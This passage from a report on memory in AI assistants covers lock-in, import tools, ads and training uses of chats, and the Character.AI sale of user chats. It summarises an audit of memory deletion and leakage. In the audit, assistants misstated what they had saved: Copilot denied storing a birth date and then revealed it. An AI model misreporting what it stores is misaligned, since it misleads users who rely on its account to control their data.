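The claim that memory keeps customers from leaving comes mostly from people outside the companies. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future*, reports an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an assistant with "infinite, perfect memory". Kantrowitz concluded that leaving ChatGPT could become extremely difficult and that memory was a potential moat, an advantage competitors can't easily overcome. By his account, Altman believes that people will get to know an assistant, invest in it and stick around, but "moat" and "lock in" are Kantrowitz's words. The host of the Limitless Podcast also used "moat", telling the heads of OpenAI's memory team that they had built the most valuable one in AI.

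Altman was more direct about business customers, predicting in Kantrowitz's fuller account, *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, that they will connect their data to OpenAI's systems and that this will be "pretty sticky too".

*Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), a Google announcement aimed at users of rival assistants, says that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Android Authority reports that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their memory and chat history. Both claims are plausible, but neither is backed by a measurement. OpenAI calls memory a critical part of ChatGPT, but the tests it published with that statement measure the quality of answers, not how many customers stay.

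### What it costs to leave

A switching cost is the time, money or convenience a user loses by moving to a rival product. Suppose a rival assistant would be worth $3 a month more to the illustrator than her current one, perhaps because it writes better. Teaching it about her work, family and preferences would take time that she values at $30, so she would break even after ten months. If she expects the rival to stay ahead for a year, she gains $6 by switching. If she expects her current assistant to catch up in six months, she would lose $12 by switching, so she stays with the product she likes less.

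Over six months, the rival would have to be worth $5 a month more to her than her current provider before switching paid off, so her current provider could raise its price by almost $2 a month without losing her.

Now suppose the rival offers a free import tool that takes a few minutes, or $1 of her time:

| How long the rival stays better | Gain from switching if she re-teaches it | Gain from switching with import |
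|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −$27 | $2 |
| 6 months | −$12 | $17 |
| 10 months | $0 | $29 |
| 12 months | $6 | $35 |

With import, switching pays off within the first month, and her current provider can no longer rely on her memory to keep her.

These numbers are invented, and a real import tool wouldn't remove the whole cost. She would still have to reconnect her mailbox and set up her scheduled tasks again. If that took another $11 worth of her time, she would need four months to break even. But she may not need to move much, because users in the diary experiment were about as satisfied with a summary as with the full history, and a summary is easy to copy.

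She could also keep both assistants for a while, especially if one is free. That would let her teach the new one gradually, while doing work she had to do anyway.

### The import contest of March 2026

Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users on 2 March 2026 and promoted a tool for importing memories from other assistants. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026), the user pastes a prompt supplied by Anthropic into the old assistant, which lists its memories and other context from past conversations in a format that Claude can easily use. The user then copies the list into Claude.

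The Verge's *Anthropic upgrades Claude's memory to attract AI switchers* notes that Claude could already import and export memories. Anthropic had now added a new prompt and a dedicated tool, and made memory available to free users. ChatGPT already offered memory on its free plan, so if Claude's memory had remained a paid feature, someone who switched to free Claude would have had nowhere to store their imported profile.

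The timing had a lot to do with a sudden rise in users. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) describes the change as an attempt to keep new consumers after several days of what Anthropic called "unprecedented demand". According to Parameter's *Claude Introduces Memory Access and History Migration Features Amid Explosive User Growth*, Claude's free use had grown by more than 60% since January, and daily sign-ups had quadrupled. The Trump administration had told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the dispute drew a lot of attention to the company. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* mentions that some ChatGPT users were also unhappy about OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense.

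The surge began before Anthropic promoted the import tool, so it shows that many people will try a rival even when they have to start from scratch, not that import attracts users. But people who open a Claude account may also keep using ChatGPT.

Google followed on 26 March with two kinds of import. For memories, Gemini uses much the same copy-and-paste method as Claude. Users can also export their whole chat history from another service and upload it to Gemini as a ZIP file, then search or continue the old conversations. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* lists a limit of five files a day, each up to 5 GB. Both imports are restricted to personal accounts and users aged 18 or over, and neither is available in the European Economic Area, Britain or Switzerland. At the same time, Google began renaming its "past chats" feature "memory".

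Import also depends on exporting data from the old service. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, people with personal accounts can request a copy of their data in the settings, while members of Business and Enterprise workspaces have to ask the workspace owner. That makes sense because the data may belong to the employer, but an employee who prefers another assistant can't simply take the work history along.

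### Two profiles instead of one

Import makes it easier to leave an assistant, but it doesn't delete the old assistant's memories. None of the steps in Google's instructions deletes anything from the old service. If the illustrator moves from ChatGPT to Gemini, ChatGPT keeps its memories of her until she removes them, and it may also keep the chat in which it listed them for export. Gemini creates a new chat containing the list. Two companies now have her profile, and she has at least three places to check if she wants to erase it.

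The list also carries over mistakes. If she still hasn't told ChatGPT about the salaried job she took in August, the list will describe her as self-employed, and Gemini will receive this as new information. She could correct the list before pasting it, and this may be her best chance to read what an assistant has inferred about her. But the tools are meant to be quick, so many people will presumably paste the text without reading it closely.

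Gaertner (2026) points out in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that Google's own demonstration shows a pasted text, self-described as "a durable synthesis" of one person's stored memories. The old assistant assembled it from remarks made over months of chats.

Memory import probably weakens lock-in, at least for facts and preferences. If users can move a profile into an assistant in a few minutes, they can move it out almost as fast, so the company has to keep them in some other way. But competition for users who switch also rewards companies for keeping profiles, because an assistant that deleted its memories after each task would have little use for an imported one. So far, Anthropic and Google have competed to make memory easier to move. Neither has used import to offer new users a fresh start, such as by helping them delete the profile stored with their previous assistant.

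No company appears to have published how many people have used these tools or how many of them later left the old service.

### Choosing an advertisement

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below answers on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. If a user has turned on memory and ad personalisation, OpenAI may use memories and recent chats to select an ad. Users can exclude past chats and memory with a separate switch, and the choice of ad then depends more on the current conversation. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, users who decline personalisation when ChatGPT asks get ads based on the current topic and a few general details, such as location and device type.

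Memory could considerably affect which ad appears. Suppose the illustrator asks for help packing for a weekend away. OpenAI might choose an ad for suitcases based on that chat alone. If ChatGPT also remembers that she has a baby, a travel cot would be a better guess, and an advertiser might pay more to reach her.

OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it never sells user data to advertisers, who see only totals such as views and clicks. It doesn't place ads near conversations about health or politics, and it isn't initially offering personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Free users can avoid ads if they accept fewer messages and lose access to some tools.

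OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) also says that the company may receive information from advertisers about users' purchases to help measure whether ads work. OpenAI should therefore be able to compare how well ads perform when chosen with and without memory. It hasn't published such a comparison, so there is no public figure for how much a remembered fact adds to an ad's value.

Google, by contrast, says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will clearly tell users if that changes. It says this in the questions and answers that accompany its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which it updated on 10 August. However, if someone adds a product to a Google shopping cart from Gemini, Google saves the cart and order data in Google Wallet, where it can use the data for ads, depending on the user's settings.

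Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has connected its assistant to advertising more directly. It announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and ads people see in its apps. It excluded subjects such as health, religion and politics, and the change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Some of these details may have changed since the announcement.

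Advertising can't be the main reason assistants have memory. OpenAI launched memory almost two years before it tested ads, and it has usually given new forms of memory first to Plus and Pro subscribers, who see no ads. Claude has memory too, and Gulf News' *ChatGPT now shows ads to free users* reports that Anthropic aired a Super Bowl commercial to point out that Claude has no ads. But once a company sells ads, it has a new reason to keep memory on for the people who see them.

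### Material for the next model

On personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, OpenAI uses conversations to train its models unless the user opts out. Memory has a separate setting, so a user can turn memory off and still contribute to training, or opt out of training while the assistant keeps a detailed memory. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user gives an answer in it a thumbs up or down.

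Training is therefore mainly a reason to store conversations, since a company could train on millions of chats without letting the assistant remember any of them in later chats. Memory may increase the supply of training data indirectly if people tell an assistant more once it remembers them, as some users of AI companions said they did. It could also discourage people from deleting old chats that the assistant might still use.

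Long personal conversations may be particularly useful to companies. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes long, emotionally candid dialogue as the kind of material companies use to make chatbots sound more human and keep users engaged. The article doesn't estimate how much this improves a model, and the assistant companies don't appear to have published an estimate.

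Google tied storage more closely to training. Under its August terms, users could keep Gemini chats out of training by turning off a setting called Keep Activity, but new chats then no longer appeared in their activity, and connections to services such as Gmail stopped working. Users who wanted continuity therefore had to let Google train on their chats. Google seems to have loosened this arrangement since. TechSpot reported in a November headline that users could now opt out of training without losing their chat history.

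Google treats imported data like other saved activity. If someone uploads three years of ChatGPT conversations to Gemini, Google can use them to train its models. The import tool may therefore bring Google both new users and training data from its competitors' products. A person who had opted out of training at OpenAI would have to check Google's setting before uploading the file.

### Character.AI's archive goes to auction

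Character.AI's bankruptcy is the clearest example of stored conversations as a business asset. Its users talk with invented characters, often for weeks or months, and it stores every exchange. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

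Character.AI divided its assets for sale. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, but not for the app or the users' chats, so the app and its data needed another buyer. On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the bidder offered $10 million and that the judge made Character.AI reveal its backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors.

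State governments had been objecting since October. Together with the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, they asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a news summary by the anoni.net community, reports that the judge encouraged the company to consider appointing one but didn't require it to. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. In early November, it filed a draft contract for buyers that contained none of the nine conditions the states had proposed, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

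On 23 November, 42 attorneys general challenged the sale terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) says that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some chats were about suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Under the proposed terms, the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could resell the data. Character.AI had told users in that policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

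Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer and says the information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The deal excludes accounts and data belonging to users under 18. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

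The company is right that a buyer who wants to run the service needs the old conversations, because many users would have little reason to return without them. But that also makes the archive worth money, because the new owner is paying partly for the continuity that users value.

The price gives a rough idea of how much. Excluding minors, the winning bid comes to roughly $1.70 for each of about 19 million American accounts, or $1.30 in cash. That also pays for the brand, the AI models and any accounts in other countries, so the conversations alone may well be worth less. But this was a forced sale of a company with heavy losses and many lawsuits, and a healthy company's archive might fetch more. Even so, one month of a typical paid AI subscription costs several times $1.70. Companies probably gain much more from keeping a customer than from selling the customer's conversations.

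Other companies also allow for a similar transfer. OpenAI's US policy lets it pass personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy or other transaction, and disclose data to the other parties while they examine the deal. Such clauses are common, so this one doesn't mean OpenAI expects to fail. But a user who is content for one company to remember her can't be sure that the same company will always hold her data. If Character.AI had deleted conversations after 90 days, the buyer could have received at most the last 90 days of them.

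### Perhaps people just want it

A simpler explanation for all this memory is that users want it. According to Newsio (2025), Altman told reporters in August 2025, "People want memory," and called it the key to making ChatGPT personal. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but plenty of users agree. The host of the Limitless Podcast recalled complaining to a friend that ChatGPT didn't know who he was, seconds before he learned that OpenAI had released a memory feature. Gaertner quotes an independent newsletter that advised women in midlife to use ChatGPT's memory if they were tired of re-explaining their lives.

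The companies' marketing changed. Gaertner shows that OpenAI first presented memory in 2024 as a way for users to avoid repeating information. By April 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, was promising that Copilot would remember "who you are", and Altman was writing about systems that get to know people over their lives. The change could reflect what users were asking for or what companies hoped to sell them.

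Demand explains well why companies built memory and why they charged for it at first. It explains less well why most personal assistants turn memory on for people who never asked for it. It is also unclear from demand alone whether users want an assistant to remember everything indefinitely or just to stop asking the same questions.

Usefulness and lock-in are hard to separate because both predict that users will stay longer with an assistant that remembers them. An experiment could separate them by varying how easy it is to leave. A company would randomly give memory to some new users and not others, then offer half of each group a one-click way to move all their stored data, including chat history, to a rival. After six months, it would count how many users in each of the four groups had left.

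Suppose 10% of users without memory leave, whether or not they get the transfer offer. Among users with memory, 6% leave when there is no offer, so memory has reduced departures by four percentage points. If 6% still leave when they can take their memories with them, memory is probably keeping users by making the assistant more useful. If 9% leave, three of the four points came from users' reluctance to leave their memories behind. The group without memory shows whether the offer itself prompts people to leave.

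OpenAI's published memory tests don't do this, and Google's import announcement contains no figures on who switches or stays. The diary experiment measured satisfaction, not whether people left. No company appears to have published results from an experiment like this one. Adding a group whose memories expire after 90 days would also show how much of the commercial benefit depends on keeping memories longer.

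## What can users see, change and delete, and does deletion work?

Until a company limits how long memories last, users have to delete whatever they want its assistant to forget. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all let users view memories, delete them and turn memory off, but controls with the same name can work differently in different products. Deletion doesn't always work, either. In a summer 2026 audit of five assistants, all five still revealed some personal details two days after researchers had deleted everything they could. ChatGPT, Replika and Copilot revealed much more than Gemini and Claude, although weaknesses in the audit make its exact figures uncertain.

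### What each control does

Viewing and editing are the simplest controls. Anthropic says the Topics list in Claude's settings contains everything Claude remembers. Users change an entry by describing the correction in a text box, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. ChatGPT users can type a correction or highlight the part of the memory summary that is wrong. Gemini has a similar summary, but only for eligible users. Gemini users can also save facts and instructions, such as "always give me vegetarian recipes", and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to edit or delete them one by one.

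Turning memory off is less straightforward. It stops the assistant from using what it has stored, but it may not delete anything.

| | Turning memory off | Erasing memory | Turning it on again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats stay | "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows | ChatGPT may write new memories from old chats |
| Claude | "Pause" keeps all memories | "Reset" deletes all memories, including those in projects | Old memories return after a pause but not after a reset |
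| Gemini | Effect on stored memories not stated | The user deletes entries in the summary, and past chats | Not stated |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories stay; details from past chats go after 30 days | The user deletes saved memories, and past chats | Saved memories are still there |

Suppose the illustrator chooses "Delete and turn off memory" in ChatGPT in October. ChatGPT deletes the remembered information in her summary but keeps the April chat about her tax return. If she turns memory on again in December, ChatGPT may use that chat to write a new note about her baby. To prevent this, she must also delete the chat. OpenAI also tells users to remove the information from every other source ChatGPT can use, including archived chats.

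Users can turn off Claude's memory by pausing or resetting it. If a user pauses it for October and resumes in November, the old memories come back, but Claude doesn't add anything from the October chats. If she resets it instead, Claude permanently deletes its memories and starts from scratch when she turns memory on again.

A reset doesn't delete her chats, so on a paid plan Claude's search could still find the mention of the baby in the April chat after the note is gone. If she turns off the setting for sensitive topics, Claude removes any sensitive items it has already saved.

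Claude users can't keep memory on in chat while turning it off in Cowork, as TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) points out. Someone who doesn't want personal details to influence Cowork has to delete those details, turn memory off in both places, or run Cowork on their own computer, where it doesn't use memory.

To stop Gemini from using information from a chat, users have to delete the chat. Google says it aims to remove deleted activity from view immediately and then starts deleting it from storage. Deleting a chat doesn't remove a public link the user has created for it. If a user deletes an email in Gmail, Gemini may continue to use information from the email for several days.

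Turning off Gemini's Keep Activity setting only pauses Gemini's access to connected apps such as Gmail. Turning it back on restores access to every app the user had connected before.

Microsoft's office Copilot keeps saved memories until the user deletes them. Details it has inferred from past chats disappear within seven days of the user deleting every chat that mentioned them.

In workplace accounts, whether turning off memory also deletes it depends on the assistant. When an organisation's owner turns off Claude's memory, Anthropic immediately deletes every member's memories. Copilot stops using saved memories but keeps them when an administrator turns memory off. Microsoft also lets administrators search for and delete employees' memories. Owners of Claude organisations can't view or edit an individual's memories in the settings, but the data they export includes those memories.

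### Incomplete summaries

Columbia Journalism Review counted the phrase "You're in control" five times in OpenAI's memory documentation. Users need to know what is stored to control what is deleted, particularly because Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT starts most saved memories itself. OpenAI says that its memory summary can leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. Someone who finds nothing about their health in the summary therefore can't conclude that ChatGPT has stored nothing about it.

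ChatGPT may also list sources below an answer, such as an old chat or an email. This can help a user trace a surprising remark, but the list may not include everything that shaped the answer. Google warns that Gemini can wrongly label an answer as using saved information.

Choosing "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT's summary makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the chat, file or email it came from. That may be enough for a user going through a divorce who wants to avoid seeing a partner's name. Locking a chat also doesn't delete what ChatGPT had already remembered from it.

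After a person turns memory off, OpenAI may still use some context from their history for safety and security in what it describes as rare, high-risk situations.

### How the audit worked

In FORGETMENOT, published in November 2026, Jarin and colleagues tested whether memory controls in several commercial assistants work as documented. They collected their data in June and July from free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, the consumer version of Copilot, and Replika, an AI companion app. They considered including Meta AI and Perplexity, but report that both dropped their long-term memory features during the study.

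The researchers invented two people and gave each of them 83 personal details, such as a birth date, an income, a diagnosis and a drinking habit. They chose unusual values and combinations that an assistant would be unlikely to produce by chance. The invented people then revealed the details while using each assistant for everyday tasks, such as drafting emails.

The ordinary version of these chats contained no requests to remember anything. The other version included pasted text with words such as "remember", which sometimes appear in notes and forwarded emails. The researchers wanted to know whether such wording would make the assistant store details the user needed only for the task at hand.

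They then questioned each assistant under three settings:

- With all memory on and nothing deleted.
- With all the chats deleted but the assistant's separate memory still on.
- With both the chats and the separate memory deleted, as far as the product allowed, after a wait of 48 hours.

In some questions, the researchers asked directly whether the assistant remembered a particular detail and, if so, what it was. Others were less direct, such as a request for help with a task that needed the detail. The researchers asked each set of questions three times, which produced about 60,000 messages and replies across the five assistants. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each answer revealed the correct detail, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 99% of a sample of 500 answers.

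### What the assistants stored and what users could see

To find out what each assistant had stored separately from the chats, the researchers deleted the chats and looked at what was left. They counted a detail as stored if it appeared in the visible memory list or if the assistant revealed it at least once in reply to a direct question or a general one, such as "What do you remember about me?" These were the results for ordinary chats, as shares of the 83 details:

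| Assistant | Stored in total | In the visible list | Revealed when asked about each detail | Gap between the last two, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 71% | 31 |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 48% | 10 |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 35% | 35 |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Average | 49% | 21% | 42% | 21 |

ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 details but showed only 33 of them in its list. A user could have deleted every entry in the list without seeing the other 34. None of the passport, phone or social security numbers appeared in any assistant's list after ordinary chats.

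The average gap of 21 percentage points combines ChatGPT's incomplete list with the results for Gemini and Copilot, which showed no entries at all. Claude's gap of zero is slightly misleading, because its list and its answers each contained 21 details, but not all the same ones. Claude had stored 26 details in total, so at least five were missing from its list. Anthropic's statement that users can see everything applies to the newer topic files, which no outside researchers appear to have audited.

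The stored totals are fairly generous because they count a detail after a single correct answer, and an assistant that is asked repeatedly has several chances to guess. In the same setting, ChatGPT revealed 71% of the details at least once, but only 35% of its individual answers to direct questions revealed the right detail. A user who asks only once can't rely on an assistant's claim that it doesn't know, either. In one case, Copilot denied storing a user's birth date when asked directly, then revealed it in response to a different kind of question.

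Asking "What do you remember about me?" is no substitute for a list. Claude's replies to that question contained 6% of the details, while the list on its settings page showed 25%. Gemini's and Copilot's lists showed none, but their replies contained 17% and 18%.

The average share of information stored rose from 49% to 58% when pasted text contained phrases like "remember". Copilot's share rose from 40% to 65% and Claude's from 31% to 47%, while Replika's fell. Claude stored none of the names and identifying numbers after ordinary chats, but half of them when the pasted text contained such phrases. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise an email could therefore cause it to store more than they intended, since the sender may have written "remember" for a human reader.

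An assistant's statements about saving details were also a poor guide to what it kept. With the pasted text, Gemini acknowledged saving 82% of the details, but the researchers found only 45% in its memory after they deleted the chats. Claude acknowledged saving 21%, but the researchers found 47%.

### Private details in an outgoing email

A user may not learn that an assistant has stored something until it appears in a message to somebody else. Jarin and colleagues tested this with Gemini, the only one of the five assistants that sent emails by itself in their experiments. They used the version of the chats with pasted text, and all of Gemini's memory was on. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in the received email but not in the current conversation, since Gemini could then only have taken it from memory.

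Gemini leaked the targeted detail in 31.9% of attempts. Over the whole test, it revealed 59 of the 83 details at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. It revealed only about 10% of names and identifying numbers.

The researchers designed their requests to draw out private information, so these figures don't mean that a third of ordinary emails from Gemini contain it. They call the test a proof of concept. It shows that the leak is possible, and that protecting names and numbers isn't enough. Even if Gemini had shown users a complete list of its memories, they might not have noticed what it had put in the email.

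### What remained after deletion

The audit then tested whether the delete buttons worked. After deletion, 17.8% of ChatGPT's answers still revealed the right detail, compared with 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude. These figures are averages over both versions of the chats and both direct and indirect questions.

The next table gives more detail than those averages and covers only direct questions. "Before" means the researchers had deleted the chats but not the separate memory, and "after" means they had deleted both, as far as each product allowed.

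| Assistant | Ordinary chats: before | Ordinary chats: after | Chats with pasted text: before | Chats with pasted text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

Deleting ChatGPT's saved memories after ordinary chats reduced its correct answers by only about a quarter. It still revealed details including ulcerative colitis, drug use and estrangement from parents. Replika revealed mental health details in about 69% of its answers on that subject.

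Copilot's results are the strangest because the same deletion procedure removed almost nothing after ordinary chats but nearly everything after chats with pasted text. For ordinary chats, Copilot withheld details in response to indirect questions 73.4% of the time before deletion and 73.8% afterwards. For chats with pasted text, that share rose from 51.7% to 93.4%. The deletion may have failed or been delayed on the accounts used for ordinary chats, but the audit doesn't establish the cause.

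### Was 48 hours long enough?

Jarin and colleagues waited two days because the vendors warn that deletion can take time. That was probably long enough for Claude, because Anthropic says its older memory summary, which most users still had for at least part of the study, reflects deleted chats within 24 hours.

The researchers' two-day wait may not have been long enough for ChatGPT. OpenAI says only that deletions and memory updates can take time to spread through its systems. If a user turns off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. That is the only period OpenAI gives for clearing this kind of memory, and it is much longer than two days. It may not apply exactly, because the researchers deleted the chats and saved memories but don't mention turning off that setting. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up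 to 30 days, but it says these are for safety and debugging, so they shouldn't affect ChatGPT's answers.

Microsoft's seven-day limit covers the office version of Copilot, but the audit covered the consumer version. If the consumer version works similarly, two days would have been too short there as well.

The audit therefore measured what the assistants still revealed two days after deletion, not what they kept permanently. Asking the same questions again after 31 days would help distinguish a slow deletion from one that never happened. A slow deletion can still do harm, for example if someone deletes a diagnosis before lending their laptop to a relative for the weekend.

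### Could the assistants have guessed?

The audit counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right detail, whether the assistant had remembered it or guessed it. If an assistant with no stored information guessed at one question in ten, and a quarter of its guesses were right, it would appear to leak 2.5% of the time, slightly more than Claude's average. Gender or marital status is much easier to guess than a diagnosis. Questions about a job promotion or a move may also give away part of the answer, and such life events had the highest leakage after ordinary chats, at 20%.

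Asking the same questions from a new account, where the invented person has never been mentioned, would measure guessing. The audit doesn't report such a test, so Claude's average of 2.1% could consist largely of guesses. Grading errors also matter at rates this low, because the judging model was wrong about 1% of the time and Claude's leakage after ordinary chats was below 1%.

Guessing can't explain the higher figures as easily. With pasted text, Copilot answered only 1.9% of direct questions correctly after deletion. The questions after ordinary chats concerned the same invented people, so if Copilot guessed about as often there, guesses would account for only about two points of the 23.8%. ChatGPT's results don't allow a similar comparison because it scored high both times, and it may guess more readily than the others. But lucky guesses are unlikely to have produced ulcerative colitis,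 and they would have to be very frequent to account for more than a quarter of its answers.

### A missing button, two people and a redesign

The Gemini result doesn't really test memory deletion, because the option described in Google's instructions wasn't available on the researchers' accounts and they could delete only the chats. Gemini's "before" and "after" settings therefore involved the same deletion, yet its leakage still fell from 10.3% to zero after ordinary chats. The paper mentions the 48-hour wait only for the full deletion test, so the extra time may explain the fall. If so, Gemini's memory took time to reflect the deleted chats, which is another reason to repeat the test on ChatGPT after a month.

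Each figure also comes from very few accounts, because there were only two invented people. Asking about 83 details three times for each person gives 498 answers, but if deletion fails on an account, many of that account's answers will be wrong together. The figures are therefore much less certain than they would be with 498 independent answers. Copilot's two very different results show how much can depend on a few accounts.

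The small difference between ChatGPT and Replika therefore means little. The difference between ChatGPT and Claude is more convincing, because ChatGPT revealed more in both versions of the chats and with both kinds of question. All the accounts were free, so paying users might get different results.

Anthropic began replacing Claude's daily summary with topic files on 10 July, in the middle of the study, so the researchers may have tested the old system, the new one or both. The old system should have emptied the summary within a day of the researchers deleting the chats, but Claude still had 31% of the details afterwards. Perhaps they checked before the day was up, or the accounts had already changed to topic files, which remain after the chats they came from are deleted.

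Claude's low leakage is therefore not evidence of how well deletion works now. The redesign may help in one way, since Anthropic now leaves health and beliefs out of memory unless the user opts in, and an assistant can't leak a diagnosis it never stored. ChatGPT's memory was also changing that summer, and the researchers used the delete button for the older list of saved memories.

The paper includes no reply from any of the five companies, and none of them appears to have responded publicly.

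### Other evidence about deletion

ChatGPT users have reported similar problems. In *CRITICAL PRIVACY BUG*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user says they deleted a detailed profile in the settings and told ChatGPT to erase everything, but it still listed all the deleted information when asked about its memory in new chats. One complaint can't show how common this is or what caused it. If the old chats were still in the user's history, ChatGPT might have been using them as OpenAI's documentation describes, even if the delete button worked.

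Running an AI model on a phone, so that conversations never reach a company's servers, doesn't guarantee deletion either. *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a forensic tool from Georgia Tech that recovers deleted conversations from apps that run models on the phone. In one experiment, the tool found 26 facts the user had shared, while the original AI session could access only 14. An investigator needs forensic access to the phone's data to use the tool, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone could recover deleted ChatGPT or Claude chats this way.

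Some of the failures probably occur because summaries still contain information after the original text is deleted. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, using a memory system they could fully inspect. When they deleted only the original text, they could still recover the information from summaries in about 20% of cases. When they removed it from every stage of the system, or replaced it with a marker showing that it had been deleted, they could no longer recover it from any stage.

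## Does anything expire without the user acting?

Companies automatically delete some stored information after a set time, but this mostly applies to chats, recordings and web pages. The memories an assistant has made from them usually stay until someone deletes them, and the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot don't document any way to set an expiration date for a single memory.

### What the timers cover

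Gemini has the clearest limit. By default, Google deletes chats and other saved activity after 18 months. Users can shorten the period to 3 months, extend it to 36, or turn automatic deletion off. Microsoft says the consumer version of Copilot also keeps conversations for 18 months by default. That may have changed with the new version released on 18 August 2026, since Microsoft mentions no time limit in its privacy instructions for it.

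According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats, archived or not, stay until the user deletes them or an employer's policy removes them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also gives no automatic time limit for ordinary Claude chats on personal plans.

The other timers cover narrower things:

| Product | What the company deletes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Chats and other saved activity | After 18 months by default |
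| Gemini | Temporary chats, and all new chats while Keep Activity is off | After 72 hours |
| Copilot, consumer version | Conversations and uploaded files | After about 18 months by default |
| ChatGPT | Temporary chats | Within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser | Contents of pages the user visits | Right after summarising them |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Summaries of those pages | Within 7 days |
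| ChatGPT's Meetings plugin | Audio of the meeting | Once the notes are ready |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Some files outside the user's Library | After 48 hours |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Incognito chats | Within 30 days, unless flagged |

Many of these periods have exceptions for security or legal reasons. Companies also keep some copies for much longer, and users can't see them. If a human reviewer has read a Gemini chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account and keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own copy.

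Anthropic (2025) extended storage to five years for people who let it train models on their chats, and it removes identifying details from the stored copies. It also keeps feedback for five years. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, it can keep the chat for two years and the safety scores for seven.

Sending feedback can extend a short retention limit. With Keep Activity off, Google normally stores a Gemini chat for 72 hours. If the user reports a bad answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats and may keep them for up to three years.

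A single timer for all chats also can't suit chats that stay useful for different lengths of time. If the illustrator had prepared her tax return with Gemini in April 2026, the 18-month default would keep the chat until October 2027, long enough to help with the tax office's letter in October 2026. The three-month setting would delete it by July. But the default would also keep a question about a week-long cough for 18 months.

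### Do Gemini's memories expire with the chats?

Google doesn't say directly whether the insights Gemini draws from chats expire when the chats do, but its documents suggest that most should. Gemini personalises answers by referring to chats in the user's saved activity and drawing what Google calls "personalised insights" from them. Deleting a chat stops Gemini from using it, and Google says it starts the same removal process whether the user or the auto-delete timer deletes a chat. An expired chat should therefore also stop influencing answers.

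Google doesn't say how long an insight lasts after its chat is deleted, or whether the matching entry in the memory summary is deleted too. Gemini's leakage fell during the audit by Jarin and colleagues, which is consistent with a short delay, but they tested manual deletion, not the timer.

Even if the insights expire, a fact the user keeps mentioning won't. Each chat has its own date, so someone who asks for vegetarian recipes every month always has a recent chat containing that preference. This persistence is useful for a diet but less so for an ex-partner's name.

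Instructions that the user has asked Gemini to save are a clear exception. They stay until the user deletes them, whatever the timer setting.

### When the source goes and the memory stays

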